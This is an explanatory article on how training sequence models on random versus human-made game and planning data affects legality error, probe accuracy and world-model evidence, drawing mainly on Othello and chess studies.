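# Training sequence models on random versus human-made data: what gaps in performance say about what was learned

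## What is compared, and why a gap can mean several things

A sequence model is a computer program that predicts the next item of a sequence from the items before it. The items may be words, moves in a board game or turns on a taxi route. Researchers studying what such a model learns often prefer games and routes to ordinary text because the rules are fully known, so anyone can check a prediction against them. The training sequences can come from people, as in public archives of tournament games, or from a computer that follows the rules and otherwise chooses at random.

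Two models of the same design often differ in accuracy when one is trained on random data and the other on human-made data. The best-known example comes from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) found that 0.01 percent of predictions were illegal after training on random games, compared with 5.17 percent after training on championship games. One possible explanation is that the first model learned the rules and the second learned habits of play. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes from later tests of Othello models that a model recovers the structure of its world only as far as the training data require. But random and championship games also differ in number, in the positions they reach and in which predictions training rewards, and any of these differences could produce a gap between two models that learn in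 the same way.

### Training on the next item

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In its example, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". In practice, language models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a game model, a token is usually a move or part of one. The Othello model of Li and colleagues has a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start.

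Training begins with random parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. At each point in a training sequence, the model outputs probabilities for the next item. The penalty, called the loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the item that actually came next. The loss is 0 nats if p was 1, 0.69 if p was 0.5, and 4.6 if p was 0.01. The training procedure then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this over thousands or millions of sequences, without ever giving the model the rules or showing it the board.

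Most of the experiments use a transformer, a neural network that turns each item into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position take in information from earlier positions. The network computes a probability for every possible next item from the last layer's output at the final position.

### What a model might have learned

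Each sequence leads to a hidden situation, called its state. In Othello, the state is the arrangement of discs and whose turn it is. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines the state of a taxi route with a fixed destination as the current street corner and the destination. In the paper's seating puzzles, the state is the set of seating arrangements that the statements so far still allow. Under the paper's framework, two sequences that lead to the same state must permit exactly the same continuations.

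A model might predict well without tracking any of this if it learned enough surface statistics, which are regularities of the training sequences themselves, for instance that a certain reply usually follows a certain opening. The alternative is a world model, an internal representation of the board state and of the rules by which it changes.

Definitions of a world model vary in strictness, which matters a good deal when two models are compared. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) uses a modest definition, an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) tests for soundness, meaning that the model's chosen continuation must be legal after any legal sequence. Vafa and colleagues set the strictest standard, under which a model recovers the world only if it gives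 positive probability to all legal continuations and to no others.

The most common measurement is legality error, the share of positions in which the model's most probable next move breaks the rules. A high legality error is a bad sign, but a model can have a low one without having learned the game. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until every column is full. A model that gives each column a probability of 1/7, whatever moves have been played, will still propose a legal move in more than 99 percent of states, because columns are rarely full.

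Researchers look inside the model with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read the state from the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute as they process a sequence). Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained one probe for each square of a chessboard. Each probe takes 512 numbers from one layer and uses only weighted sums to produce a probability for each of the 13 things the square can hold (nothing, or one of six kinds of piece in two colours). A classifier this simple can hardly work out the board by itself, so its success suggests that the model has already done so. The score still needs a baseline, because Karvonen's probes classified about 75 percent of squares correctly even on an untrained network of the same shape.

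A probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the information the probe decodes. To test whether the model uses it, Li and colleagues changed the activations of their Othello model until the probe decoded a board with one disc altered, and then checked whether the predicted moves were the legal ones on the altered board. If they are, the representation helps cause the prediction.

### Three kinds of synthetic data

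In these comparisons, random data are sequences that follow the rules of a domain but are otherwise left to chance. For example, *From States to Dynamics* (2026) examines an Othello model trained on 20 million games of uniformly random legal play. Human data are sequences that people produced while pursuing a goal in the same domain. Some researchers also use games played by strong chess engines. "Curated data" is the wider term for sequences chosen for quality, whether people or engines produced them.

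Procedural data come from a simple algorithm and have no meaning. Examples in *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) include balanced brackets, sorted lists and cellular automata, in which a row of zeros and ones changes step by step under a fixed rule. An algorithm also generates random Othello games, but researchers use them differently. They train a model on random games and test it on Othello itself, whereas they train a model on brackets to see whether it then learns English or computer code more easily.

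Text written by another language model raises a different concern, that quality will decline as models train on other models' output. Such text shares much of the statistics of human text but also contains the errors of the model that wrote it. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 language models and found mixed evidence of this decline. Rephrased web text caused no degradation in one round of training, while machine-written textbooks produced some of the predicted pattern.

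### A position with four legal moves

Suppose a player has four legal moves, A, B, C and D, and a computer picks one uniformly at random. The best predictor gives each move a probability of 1/4, so its loss is ln 4, about 1.39 nats, whichever move is picked. More training cannot lower this loss, because it equals the source's entropy, which measures how random the source is. The ideal predictor for a source is one that reaches the lowest possible loss on it.

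Now suppose that people who reach the same position play A 90 percent of the time, B 9 percent and C 1 percent, and never play D. The ideal predictor reproduces those frequencies, and its average loss is

−(0.90 ln 0.90 + 0.09 ln 0.09 + 0.01 ln 0.01) ≈ 0.095 + 0.217 + 0.046 ≈ 0.36 nats.

Raw losses on the two sources are therefore not comparable. A model with a loss of 1.40 on the random games is almost perfect, while a model with a loss of 0.60 on the human games is 0.24 nats above the lowest loss it could achieve. Chawla and colleagues compare models across variants of Othello with different numbers of legal moves, so they use a score that equals 1 at the lowest possible loss and 0 for uniform guessing over the whole board. They can compute this score because they generated the games and know the true probabilities, which nobody knows for human games.

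More importantly, a model that wrongly treats D as illegal has a much higher loss on random games. If it gives D a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest evenly among A, B and C, its average loss in this position rises from 1.39 to about 2.55 nats. A model that makes the opposite mistake, treating an illegal move E as legal and giving all five moves a probability of 1/5, has a loss of ln 5, or 1.61 nats. Both mistakes raise the loss, so training on random games works against both.

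In human games, however, nobody plays the legal move D, so the lowest loss requires giving it a probability of zero, the same as for the illegal move E. Putting 1 percent of the probability on either move raises the loss by about 0.01 nats, so the loss does not distinguish between them. Balogh and Jelasity make the same point about chess, arguing that next-token training on high-quality games gives the model no way to tell illegal moves from strategically bad ones.

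This argument concerns a single position, so its implications are limited. A model uses the same parameters in every position, and people play elsewhere the kind of move they avoid here, so tracking the board may still be the most efficient way to predict human games well. The ideal predictor for human play also ranks a legal move, A, first, so the example gives no reason to expect a higher legality error from a perfectly trained model. It does show that human games put less pressure on a model to learn the rules while it is still far from perfect. It also shows that whether a model counts as having recovered the world depends on the definition. The ideal predictor for human play fails the strict standard of Vafa and colleagues because it gives a legal move no probability, but in this position it passes the soundness test of Balogh and Jelasity.

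Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, ran essentially this example on real models. They took a language model with nine billion parameters and trained it further on plans for two kinds of puzzle, stacking blocks and delivering packages by plane. Some copies of the model learned from a conventional solver's efficient plans, called optimal in the paper, and others from an equal number of random walks, which are chains of valid actions picked by chance. On puzzles of the size used in training, both groups produced valid plans at least 97 percent of the time. The researchers then stopped at a random step of each plan, listed every next action, valid or not, and checked whether the model gave all the valid ones a higher probability than all the invalid ones. Models trained on random walks did so in about 81 percent of cases,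 and models trained on optimal plans in about 9 percent. The models trained on optimal plans put almost all their probability on the one action they were about to take and almost none on any other, valid or invalid.

Yet linear probes could tell from either model's activations, almost without error, whether an action was valid. Both models encoded the distinction, but optimal plans had not trained the model to express it in its probabilities. Results from another training set support this reading. Emami and colleagues generated random walks that never return to a state already visited, which spreads the walks over more states but rules out some valid actions. The score fell to about 29 percent, though it should have risen if variety of states were what mattered for this test. They suggest that the likely reason is the missing valid actions.

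The two ideal predictors also differ in whether they use the game's history. Under uniformly random play, the next move depends only on the legal moves in the current position, so the ideal predictor can ignore how the game got there. In human games, earlier moves can also give information about the player. Suppose half the players in the example are experts, who choose A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.99, 0.01, 0 and 0, and half are novices, who choose them with probabilities 0.81, 0.17, 0.02 and 0. The average is still 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 and 0, but a predictor that could identify the type of player from earlier moves would reduce its average loss from 0.36 to about 0.30 nats. Karvonen found that chess models trained on human games do estimate the players' skill. So a model of human play can give different predictions for two games that reach the same board even if it has tracked the board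 correctly, whereas in a model of random play those differences would be an error.

### Rival explanations of a gap

When a model trained on random data outperforms one trained on human data, there are at least six possible explanations, and several may be true at once.

- The amount of data differs. A computer can generate random sequences without limit, while human records run out. For their street-navigation models Vafa and colleagues had 91 million random walks and only 2.9 million shortest routes.
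- The variety of states differs. Good players avoid most of the positions that the rules allow, and a model may do badly on states it has hardly met. Random data do not always have the advantage here, since a random walk can go back and forth between the same few states.
- The loss rewards different things. Random data reward equal probability for every legal move; human data reward a forecast of what people choose, and may reward attention to who is playing.
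- The test set favours one model. Test sequences are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution if they do not, and a random test set is familiar ground for only one of the two models. The ranking can even reverse. When Emami and colleagues moved from puzzles with three to five blocks to puzzles with six, the models trained on plain random walks reached none of the goals, and those trained on optimal plans reached 59 percent.
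- The sequences differ in length. Human chess games often end in resignation, which random games never do, and errors are not spread evenly over a game. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) reports on a model trained on human Othello games and tested on random ones: it predicted a legal move 95 percent of the time on average, but only 88 percent of the time after 15 moves.
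- The model trained on human data relies on surface statistics, and the other model tracks the state. People usually have this explanation in mind when they cite a gap, but the gap alone cannot establish it, because each of the other five could produce a difference in accuracy between two models that both track the state imperfectly.

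## Othello: random games against championship games

Two players, black and white, play Othello on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with two discs of each colour in the centre, and black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken line of one or more opposing discs lies between it and another of the player's own discs, along a row, column or diagonal. The trapped discs then change colour. If a row contains an empty square followed by two white discs and a black one, black can play on the empty square and turn both white discs black. A player with no legal move misses a turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever has more discs wins.

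A list of past moves shows which squares are occupied, since discs never leave the board. The colours are harder to follow, because one move can flip discs in up to eight directions and the same disc may change colour many times. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), whether a move is legal depends on the arrangement of discs across the whole board, not on any simple feature of the previous move. A model that sees only moves must either work out something equivalent to the board or find shortcuts that do nearly as well.

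### One network, two training sets

Li and colleagues trained the same transformer twice, once on championship games and once on random games. It had eight layers, eight attention heads in each layer, and a vector of 512 numbers for each position in the sequence. Before training, it had no information about how the squares represented by its 60 tokens were arranged, such as that C4 is next to B4.

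The championship games came from two online archives, one with 7,605 games and the other with 132,921. Li and colleagues used 80 percent of them, about 112,000 games, for training and kept the rest for validation. The random set had 20 million games for training and 3.8 million for validation. They measured each model's legality error on the validation games, then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. The linear probes used only weighted sums, and the nonlinear probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer. The table gives their results, with the best layer for each kind of probe.

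| | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games used for training | none | about 112,000 | 20 million |
| Most probable move is illegal | 93.29% | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Squares misread by linear probe | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Squares misread by nonlinear probe | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The random training set was almost 180 times larger than the championship one, so separating the effects of randomness and quantity would require training sets of equal size.

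The nonlinear probes show that both models encode a good deal of the board. A probe that predicts "empty" for every square is wrong on 47 percent of them, and a probe on an untrained network is wrong on about 25 percent, because even that network passes on some information about past moves. The error falls to 9.4 percent (six of the 64 squares) after training on championship games and to 1.7 percent (about one square) after training on random games. The championship model therefore encodes the board less accurately, but it has probably learned more than which moves tend to follow which.

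The two models also differ in which layers let the probes recover the board most accurately. In the random-trained model, the error falls from 11.3 percent after the first layer to 1.7 percent after the seventh. In the championship model, it is lowest after the fourth layer and then rises back to 12.4 percent. This may be because the later layers of the championship model are used to choose a good move, for which the exact colour of every disc matters less, or because 112,000 games were too few to train those layers well. Li and colleagues repeated the probing 100 times with different random seeds and found standard deviations of at most 0.1 percentage points, so chance in training the probes does not explain the difference.

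### How the random games came about

A program can generate random games in two natural ways, which give different data. It can choose uniformly among the legal moves at every turn, or it can choose uniformly among all possible finished games, which are the leaves of the game tree (the branching diagram of every way a game can go). Suppose a player has two legal moves, A and B, and that three different finished games are possible after A but only one after B. Choosing among moves gives A a probability of 1/2, while choosing among leaves gives it 3/4.

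In a real game the imbalance could be enormous, because few finished games follow a move that leads to an early end. With leaf sampling, such a move would almost never appear in the data, although it is legal. Random games would then leave out some legal moves, much as human games do, and would do less to train the model to distinguish rare legal moves from illegal ones.

Li and colleagues write that they sampled uniformly over leaves of the game tree. Later evidence suggests that this wording was loose and that their program chose uniformly among the legal moves at each turn. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) studies the original random-trained model and describes its training moves as uniformly chosen. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that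 the model gives each of K legal moves a probability of 1/K, whereas a model trained on uniformly sampled leaves would favour moves that lead to more possible games.

In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba tested directly whether moves were uniformly random, though on a different collection of random games. They grouped almost a million games by their first five moves and compared the sixth moves in each group with a uniform choice. No group of at least 400 games differed significantly from uniform at the 0.001 level.

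The way players choose moves can affect a model's accuracy even when the number of training games stays the same. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained two models of the same design on 5 million games each. In one set, the players chose uniformly among legal moves. In the other, they had a favourite corner and played the legal move nearest to it 80 percent of the time and a random legal move otherwise. Each model predicted a legal move in 99.8 percent of positions when tested on the kind of games it was trained on. But on the unbiased games, the model trained on corner-seeking play predicted a legal move in only 98.6 percent of positions, an error rate of 1.4 percent instead of 0.2 percent.

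The amount of training data cannot explain that difference. Unfamiliar positions might explain it, as might the weaker pressure to learn moves that players rarely chose. But the bias did no visible harm in familiar positions, where the championship model of Li and colleagues did badly. Baldwin's players imitate human bias only weakly, though. They choose a fifth of their moves at random, so they still play every legal move occasionally, while strong human players avoid some moves altogether.

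### Removing an opening

Storing the training games would do little to lower a model's error on new games, because six options at each turn allow about 60 million different sequences in ten moves, three times the number of random training games. Li and colleagues still ran a control for this. They trained a model on 20 million new random games, none of which began with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves in Othello. This removed a quarter of the game tree, and the model had an error of 0.02 percent on games it had not seen.

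This rules out memorizing whole games as an explanation. The model had never seen a sequence that began with C5. Even if the test games used all four openings equally often and every mistake fell in the C5 games, the error in those games would be only about 0.08 percent.

The control does not rule out surface statistics in a broader sense. Li and colleagues note that different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so some positions from the missing quarter may have appeared in training by another route. C5 was also excluded only as a first move and could still be played later. More importantly, a shortcut that depends on a few neighbouring squares would carry over from the other three openings, because discs on certain squares that usually mean a certain move is legal would do so whatever the first move was. The control also used only random games, so it does not show how the championship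 model makes its predictions.

### Editing the board inside the model

Li and colleagues also edited the board that the probes decode, to test whether the model's predictions depend on it.

They began with an unfinished game and picked one square whose colour they wanted to change, say from white to black. Call the real board B and the altered board B′. They ran the game through the first few layers and took the activations x at the latest move. A nonlinear probe reading x would decode B. They then calculated how far the probe's answer was from B′, using the same kind of loss as in training, and shifted the activations slightly in the direction that reduced this loss:

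x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L is the probe's loss measured against B′, and α sets the step size. The probe stayed fixed, and after enough steps it decoded the altered board.

A single edit was not enough, because the next layer drew on activations from earlier moves, which still reflected the old board, and this partly undid the change. So Li and colleagues repeated the edit after each subsequent layer, through to the last. Starting at the fourth layer worked best. Earlier layers did not yet represent the board reliably, and starting very late left the model too few layers to adapt its predictions.

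They counted the legal moves on B′, took that many moves from the top of the model's ranking, and compared the two sets. Each illegal move in the model's set counted as an error, as did each legal move missing from it. They ran 1,000 cases in which normal play could produce the altered board and 1,000 in which it could not. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 in the first group and from 2.59 to 0.06 in the second. Because the two sets are the same size, each wrong move produces two errors, so an average of 0.12 means one wrong move in about 17 positions.

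The second group is more impressive because no training game can have contained those boards, so the model could not have associated them with particular continuations. It must have computed its predictions at least partly from the information that the edit changed.

These results appear to come only from the model trained on random games. Li and colleagues use that model for the worked example in an appendix, and their reason there for choosing the error measure is also based on it. The figures of 0.12 and 0.06 therefore don't show whether the championship model uses its board.

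Li and colleagues applied a related technique to both models. They flipped each disc in the model's internal board, one at a time, and measured how much the probability of the model's preferred move dropped. In the random-trained model, the discs that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the championship model, those discs usually mattered too, along with many others across the board. Li and colleagues conclude that this model learned to make strategically good moves rather than to follow the rules. Their maps of these effects, shown for a handful of positions, fit that reading. The maps also suggest that the championship model uses its internal board, since a model relying only on sequences of moves would not be expected to respond to such edits in a sensible pattern.

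### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

The linear probes did badly on both models, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear form. Nanda and colleagues found a simpler explanation. The model encodes each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). It does this because it predicts moves for both players, and swapping the colours of all the discs turns white's problem into black's.

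This is enough to make a linear probe for black and white fail. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour, +1 for black and −1 for white, is then m × t. No weighted sum of m and t equals their product, so a linear probe cannot recover the colour even when both numbers are easy to read, though a nonlinear probe can combine them.

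Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" and reached up to 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with about 75 percent for linear probes on black and white in the same model. They also used a simpler intervention, adding a fixed vector to the activations in each layer in the direction of "mine" or "yours". This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the older method, which took many small steps guided by a nonlinear probe. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc and left 0.02 errors.

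Given this discovery, we can learn little about either model from the linear probes' error rates, which were above 20 percent for both, because the probes were trained to detect the wrong features. The nonlinear results are a better basis for comparing the two models. The championship model may also contain a linear board in terms of "mine" and "yours", but Nanda and colleagues studied only the random-trained model.

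Nanda and colleagues also traced how the model computes parts of the board. Attention in the first layer gathers the moves already played, and a probe placed directly after that step can separate empty from occupied squares with 98.9 percent accuracy. The model also encodes which discs the latest move flipped. This was surprising because a transformer cannot update one board after every move, as a person would. That would take about as many layers as there are moves in the game, up to 60, and this model has eight.

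Baldwin tested the "mine" and "yours" board more drastically by replacing all the activations at the latest move with numbers computed from the board of a different game. After replacements in the middle layers, the model predicted moves that were mostly legal on the new board. But smaller edits sometimes had side effects. In one position, Baldwin flipped the disc on A1, which should not have changed the legal moves. The edit also flipped B2 in the model's internal board, and the model then gave a low probability to a legal move on B4. Either the model does not keep the two squares fully separate, or the probe had picked up a correlation between them.

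### Many local rules

Finding a readable board that affects the predictions doesn't explain how the model computes the board or uses it to predict a move. According to Singh and colleagues, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that many individual neurons (the units that make up a layer) in the model trained on random games act as small local heuristics. One neuron in an early layer fires when the latest move was on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the internal board towards showing the opponent's discs on B4, C4 and D4.

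This is a good guess, since a disc on A4 has often just trapped its neighbours in that line, but it isn't a rule of Othello. The move may have trapped discs only along a different line, in which case B4 keeps its colour. The model needs other neurons to correct the mistake. It also needs separate neurons for the same situation elsewhere on the board, even though the same rules apply there.

Lin and colleagues found a second kind of neuron in later layers, which detects specific patterns that make a particular move legal. To find these neurons automatically, Singh and colleagues built a decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board) for each neuron and checked how well it predicted when the neuron would fire. In one of the later layers, trees with at most four questions in a row accounted for more than 70 percent of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

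Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons that, according to the trees, detect one specific pattern. Outside the centre of the board, the probability of the corresponding move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 percent of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 8 percent of the positions where a different pattern did. So the neurons do roughly what the trees indicate, but in most positions the model had other ways to reach the right answer. They accept that their method misses part of the computation, including circuits for flipped discs that other researchers have found and that do not take the form of simple rules.

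A model can apply the rules by detecting local patterns. A move is legal in Othello if at least one line from the square contains one or more opposing discs followed by one of the player's own. A corner square has 18 such patterns, because it has three lines and each can have between one and six trapped discs. Counting every square, direction and length gives roughly a thousand patterns for the whole board, fewer than the number of neurons in a single layer. A model that detected all of them correctly would apply the rule for legal moves perfectly, if inelegantly. The guesswork is mainly in the earlier step of working out the discs' colours.

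The model also seems to use different methods at different stages of the game. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move on, the model's set of predicted moves was often correct at an earlier layer than its representation of the board. This was true even when they checked only the discs that make each legal move possible, instead of all 64 squares. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a crude test, such as whether a square is empty and has the right discs around it, might be enough. Yet editing the board representation still changed the predictions late in the game, leaving 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that several circuits work in parallel, only some of which use the full board.

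A much smaller network can predict legal moves well without using the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) applied the same methods to Othello models of different sizes. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head, predicted legal moves about 95 percent of the time. Linear probes could read a board from its activations, but according to the paper, the model's predictions did not depend on that board. The predictions of a four-layer model did. The championship model of Li and colleagues scored 94.83 percent, close to the one-layer model, so its accuracy alone does not show that it needed a board. The probes and the maps are better evidence that it uses one.

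### Illegal moves over a whole game

Li and colleagues counted only the model's most probable move. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba later had the random-trained model generate 1,000 entire games, drawing each move at random according to the model's own probabilities. A move was illegal if it used an occupied square, trapped no discs, or was legal only for the other player. The probability of an illegal move rose during the game and reached 7.1 percent at the end.

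That looks irreconcilable with an error of 0.01 percent, but the two numbers measure different things. Although the main text describes the 7.1 percent as a probability for the next move, the appendix defines it as cumulative. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gives to illegal moves at successive turns, the reported quantity after t turns is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₜ),

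averaged over the games that are still legal at that point. It is the probability of at least one illegal move so far. Such a number climbs during a game even if the risk at each turn is constant, so the climb alone is no evidence that the model gets worse towards the end. A cumulative 7.1 percent over 58 moves corresponds to about 0.13 percent per move.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba also counted actual violations and found that 11.5 percent of the games contained at least one. This is higher than 7.1 percent probably because the average drops each game after its first illegal move, and many of the dropped games are those with the greatest risk. An equal risk of about 0.21 percent on each of 58 moves would give the same 11.5 percent.

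The remaining difference between 0.2 and 0.01 percent comes from the choice of measure. In a position with ten legal moves, a model might give each a probability of 9.98 percent and divide the last 0.2 percent among illegal squares. Its most probable move is legal, so it makes no error by the standard of Li and colleagues. But if it samples its moves from these probabilities and faces a similar position at each of 58 turns, about 11 percent of its games will contain an illegal move.

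The top-move measure can also hide larger mistakes. Suppose there are nine legal moves and the model wrongly treats a tenth move as legal, giving each of the ten a probability of about 10 percent. Tiny differences then determine which move ranks first, and the illegal one will do so only about one time in ten. The measure cannot detect the opposite mistake, giving a legal move no probability, so a model that predicted only one legal move in every position would have a perfect score.

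### What a near-zero error leaves open

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* interprets the Othello model as having learned an internal model of both the rules and the board. The evidence that it learned the board is strong. In addition to the interventions, *From States to Dynamics* tests how the model handles flipped discs. Cao, Hindupur and Ba collected 1,000 positions in which one legal move flips exactly one disc and another legal move leaves that disc alone. The probe's reading of the disc switched sides after the first move but not after the second, and the gap between the two readings was very large.

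Even so, the model's internal board is not perfect. In the layer studied, a linear probe classified 99.4 percent of squares correctly, or about one error every two or three boards. Some of those errors may come from the probe rather than the model, and many would not affect which moves are legal.

The claim about the rules is harder to support. Researchers have found many local rules in the random-trained model, some exact and some only usually right, along with shortcuts that take over late in the game. A clean rule would apply in the same way to every square at every stage of the game and never fail. With this mix of rules and shortcuts, the model's first choice is illegal in one position out of 10,000, whereas a short program that applied the rules of Othello would never choose an illegal move.

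When the test games resemble the training games, a low error is also weaker evidence that a model learned clean rules. A collection of heuristics tuned on 20 million random games will naturally do well on more random games. This is easy to overlook because random games spread over so much of the game tree that they seem to test everything. Baldwin's corner-seeking model shows that the same approach can look almost perfect on one kind of game and make seven times as many errors on another.

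The original contrast between a model that learned the rules and one that learned habits of play is therefore too sharp. Both models rely on heuristics and both represent the board, but the random-trained model gets far more of it right. How much that difference matters depends on the task. When Vafa and colleagues later forced both models to continue from moves they had not chosen, the championship model did far worse than its 5.17 percent error rate would suggest.

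## Whether the number of games explains the gap

Li and colleagues described their two training sets as a contrast between quality and quantity. Championship games record the moves of skilled players but are scarce, whereas a computer can produce millions of random games. The comparison therefore changed both the quality and the number of games, which readers noticed early. In *Large language models learn to represent the world*, on the forum LessWrong, the user gjm (2023) first guessed that the network was too small to learn both the legal moves and good strategy. Another user, Vaniver, suggested that strong players never make many of the legal moves, so several sets of rules fit their games equally well.

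gjm doubted this. A model that had learned rules that were too narrow would predict too few moves, but its first choice would still be legal. After noticing how much larger the random set was, gjm came to think that size was the main cause, and regretted that Li and colleagues had not also trained a model on a random set as small as the championship one. In that discussion gjm put the ratio at 14 to one, about a tenth of the real figure, so the objection was stronger than its author realized. A third participant added that a model could know the rules perfectly and still choose illegal moves if it got the board slightly wrong. That fits the probe results for the championship model, which misread about six squares per board.

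### Othello models with fewer games

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, came close to running the missing experiment. They trained seven language models on championship and random game sets of several sizes. Some had already been trained on ordinary text, which might give them a head start, so the table leaves those out and gives the range across the others. The last two rows add models trained on random games by Baldwin and by Li and colleagues.

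| Training games | Error after championship games | Error after random games |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 4.8–17.7% | 23.7–37.8% |
| Full championship set | 3.6–5.7% | |
| 200,000 | | 13.6–21.2% |
| 5 million (Baldwin) | | 0.2% |
| 20 million (Li and colleagues) | | 0.01% |

At 20,000 games the gap reverses, and even the worst model trained on championship games makes fewer errors than the best one trained on random games. Models trained on the full championship set, which has fewer than 200,000 games, make less than half as many errors as those trained on 200,000 random games. The original figure of 5.17 percent falls inside Yuan and Søgaard's range for championship data, so the two experiments agree where they overlap. Random play produces a low error only in quantities that no archive of human Othello games can match.

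Yuan and Søgaard tested each model on its own kind of game, and a legal move is easier to predict in championship games, so the gap doesn't show that championship games teach the rules better. Suppose a position has ten legal moves, and a half-trained model can't distinguish them from two illegal squares. In a random game, it is equally likely to rank any of the twelve first, so its first choice will be illegal about one time in six. In a championship game, the same model may have learned that players choose one particular move 60 percent of the time. It then ranks that move first and makes no error, though it is no better at ruling out the two illegal squares.

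Championship games also repeat one another because strong players share a stock of openings, whereas random games diverge quickly. Othello has about 55,000 possible seven-move sequences, so a model trained on 20,000 random games soon encounters sequences it has never seen. A low error on championship games may therefore come partly from surface statistics, and testing both models on both kinds of game is the only way to find out how much.

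The error also falls unevenly as the number of random games grows. Going from 20,000 games to 200,000 divided it by about 1.75. If each further tenfold increase had done the same, 20 million games would still have left an error of roughly 4 to 7 percent. Instead, the error almost disappears, and Yuan and Søgaard found that it fell sharply between 2 million and 20 million games.

One possible reason is that the model changes its method. It may be able to learn only crude shortcuts from a few hundred thousand games, but with millions it may learn to track the board. Part of the sharpness could also come from the measure. Tiny differences in probability can decide which move ranks first, so a small improvement in many positions can remove most of the errors at once. Probing models of every size would help separate the two explanations.

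The number of different games is also separate from the amount of training. Baldwin trained a model on 5 million random games for 40 passes, or 200 million games counting repeats, and its error was 0.2 percent. So with enough passes, much of the fall in error can happen with only 5 million different games. Too few human Othello games exist to check whether they would produce a similar fall. Chess is a better test because online sites have recorded well over a billion games.

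### Human chess games in growing numbers

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a 12-layer transformer on sets of 15,000, 50,000 and 200,000 games from a database of good-quality chess. They wrote each move as two squares, so f1b5 means the piece on f1 moves to b5. This notation let them test the model's tracking of the board without training a probe. They gave it the moves so far and a starting square, then checked whether the ending square it predicted was legal.

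They did this for 1,000 positions reached after 51 to 100 moves, late enough that memory of openings would help little, and left out pawns. In one version of the test, the starting square held the piece that the player actually moved next, and in the other it held a different piece that could also move legally.

| Human chess games used for training | Illegal prediction for the piece the player moved | Illegal prediction for another piece |
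|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 26.0% | 34.5% |
| 50,000 | 7.1% | 14.2% |
| 200,000 | 2.3% | 8.1% |

All the models in the table have the same design and were trained on games from the same source, so the improvement comes from the larger training set. These error rates are not directly comparable with those for Othello, because the model here is given half of the move in advance. But they show that a model trained on human games can make many illegal predictions simply because it was trained on too few games.

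But the two columns improve at different rates. Between the smallest and the largest set, the error falls to about an eleventh for the pieces that players moved but only to about a quarter for the other pieces. Toshniwal and colleagues explain that the other pieces often have legal moves but no sensible ones, and the model learned from games of people making sensible moves. They also checked as many of the model's top predictions as there were legal ending squares. After 200,000 games, about 86 percent of these predictions were legal for the piece that the player moved, compared with 97.7 percent of its first choices. More human games help with every kind of move, but least with the moves that people avoid.

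The same experiments count against gjm's first guess, that the network was too small. With 15,000 training games, 67.8 percent of a 24-layer model's predictions were legal, compared with 74.0 percent for the 12-layer model. With 200,000 games, the larger model was only slightly better, at 98.2 percent compared with 97.7. After 15,000 games, the 12-layer model mainly lacked a reliable record of where the pieces were. When Toshniwal and colleagues added occasional hints to the training games about which kind of piece was moving, its legal predictions rose from 74.0 to 88.4 percent, although the test games contained no hints. With 200,000 games, the hints made almost no difference to this score because the model had learned to work out the same information from the moves.

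A larger training set usually means longer training. Stöckl (2021), in *Watching a Language Model Learning Chess*, separated the two by comparing models after equal training time. The training sets had about 100,000, 577,000 and 2.2 million human games, and Stöckl counted how many legal moves each model generated before its first illegal one. The models with the smallest set did clearly worst from common openings. From positions ten moves into real games, and from positions reached by ten random moves, more games helped every model, while network size made little difference. The random positions were still much harder, and the models made only a few legal moves from them on average.

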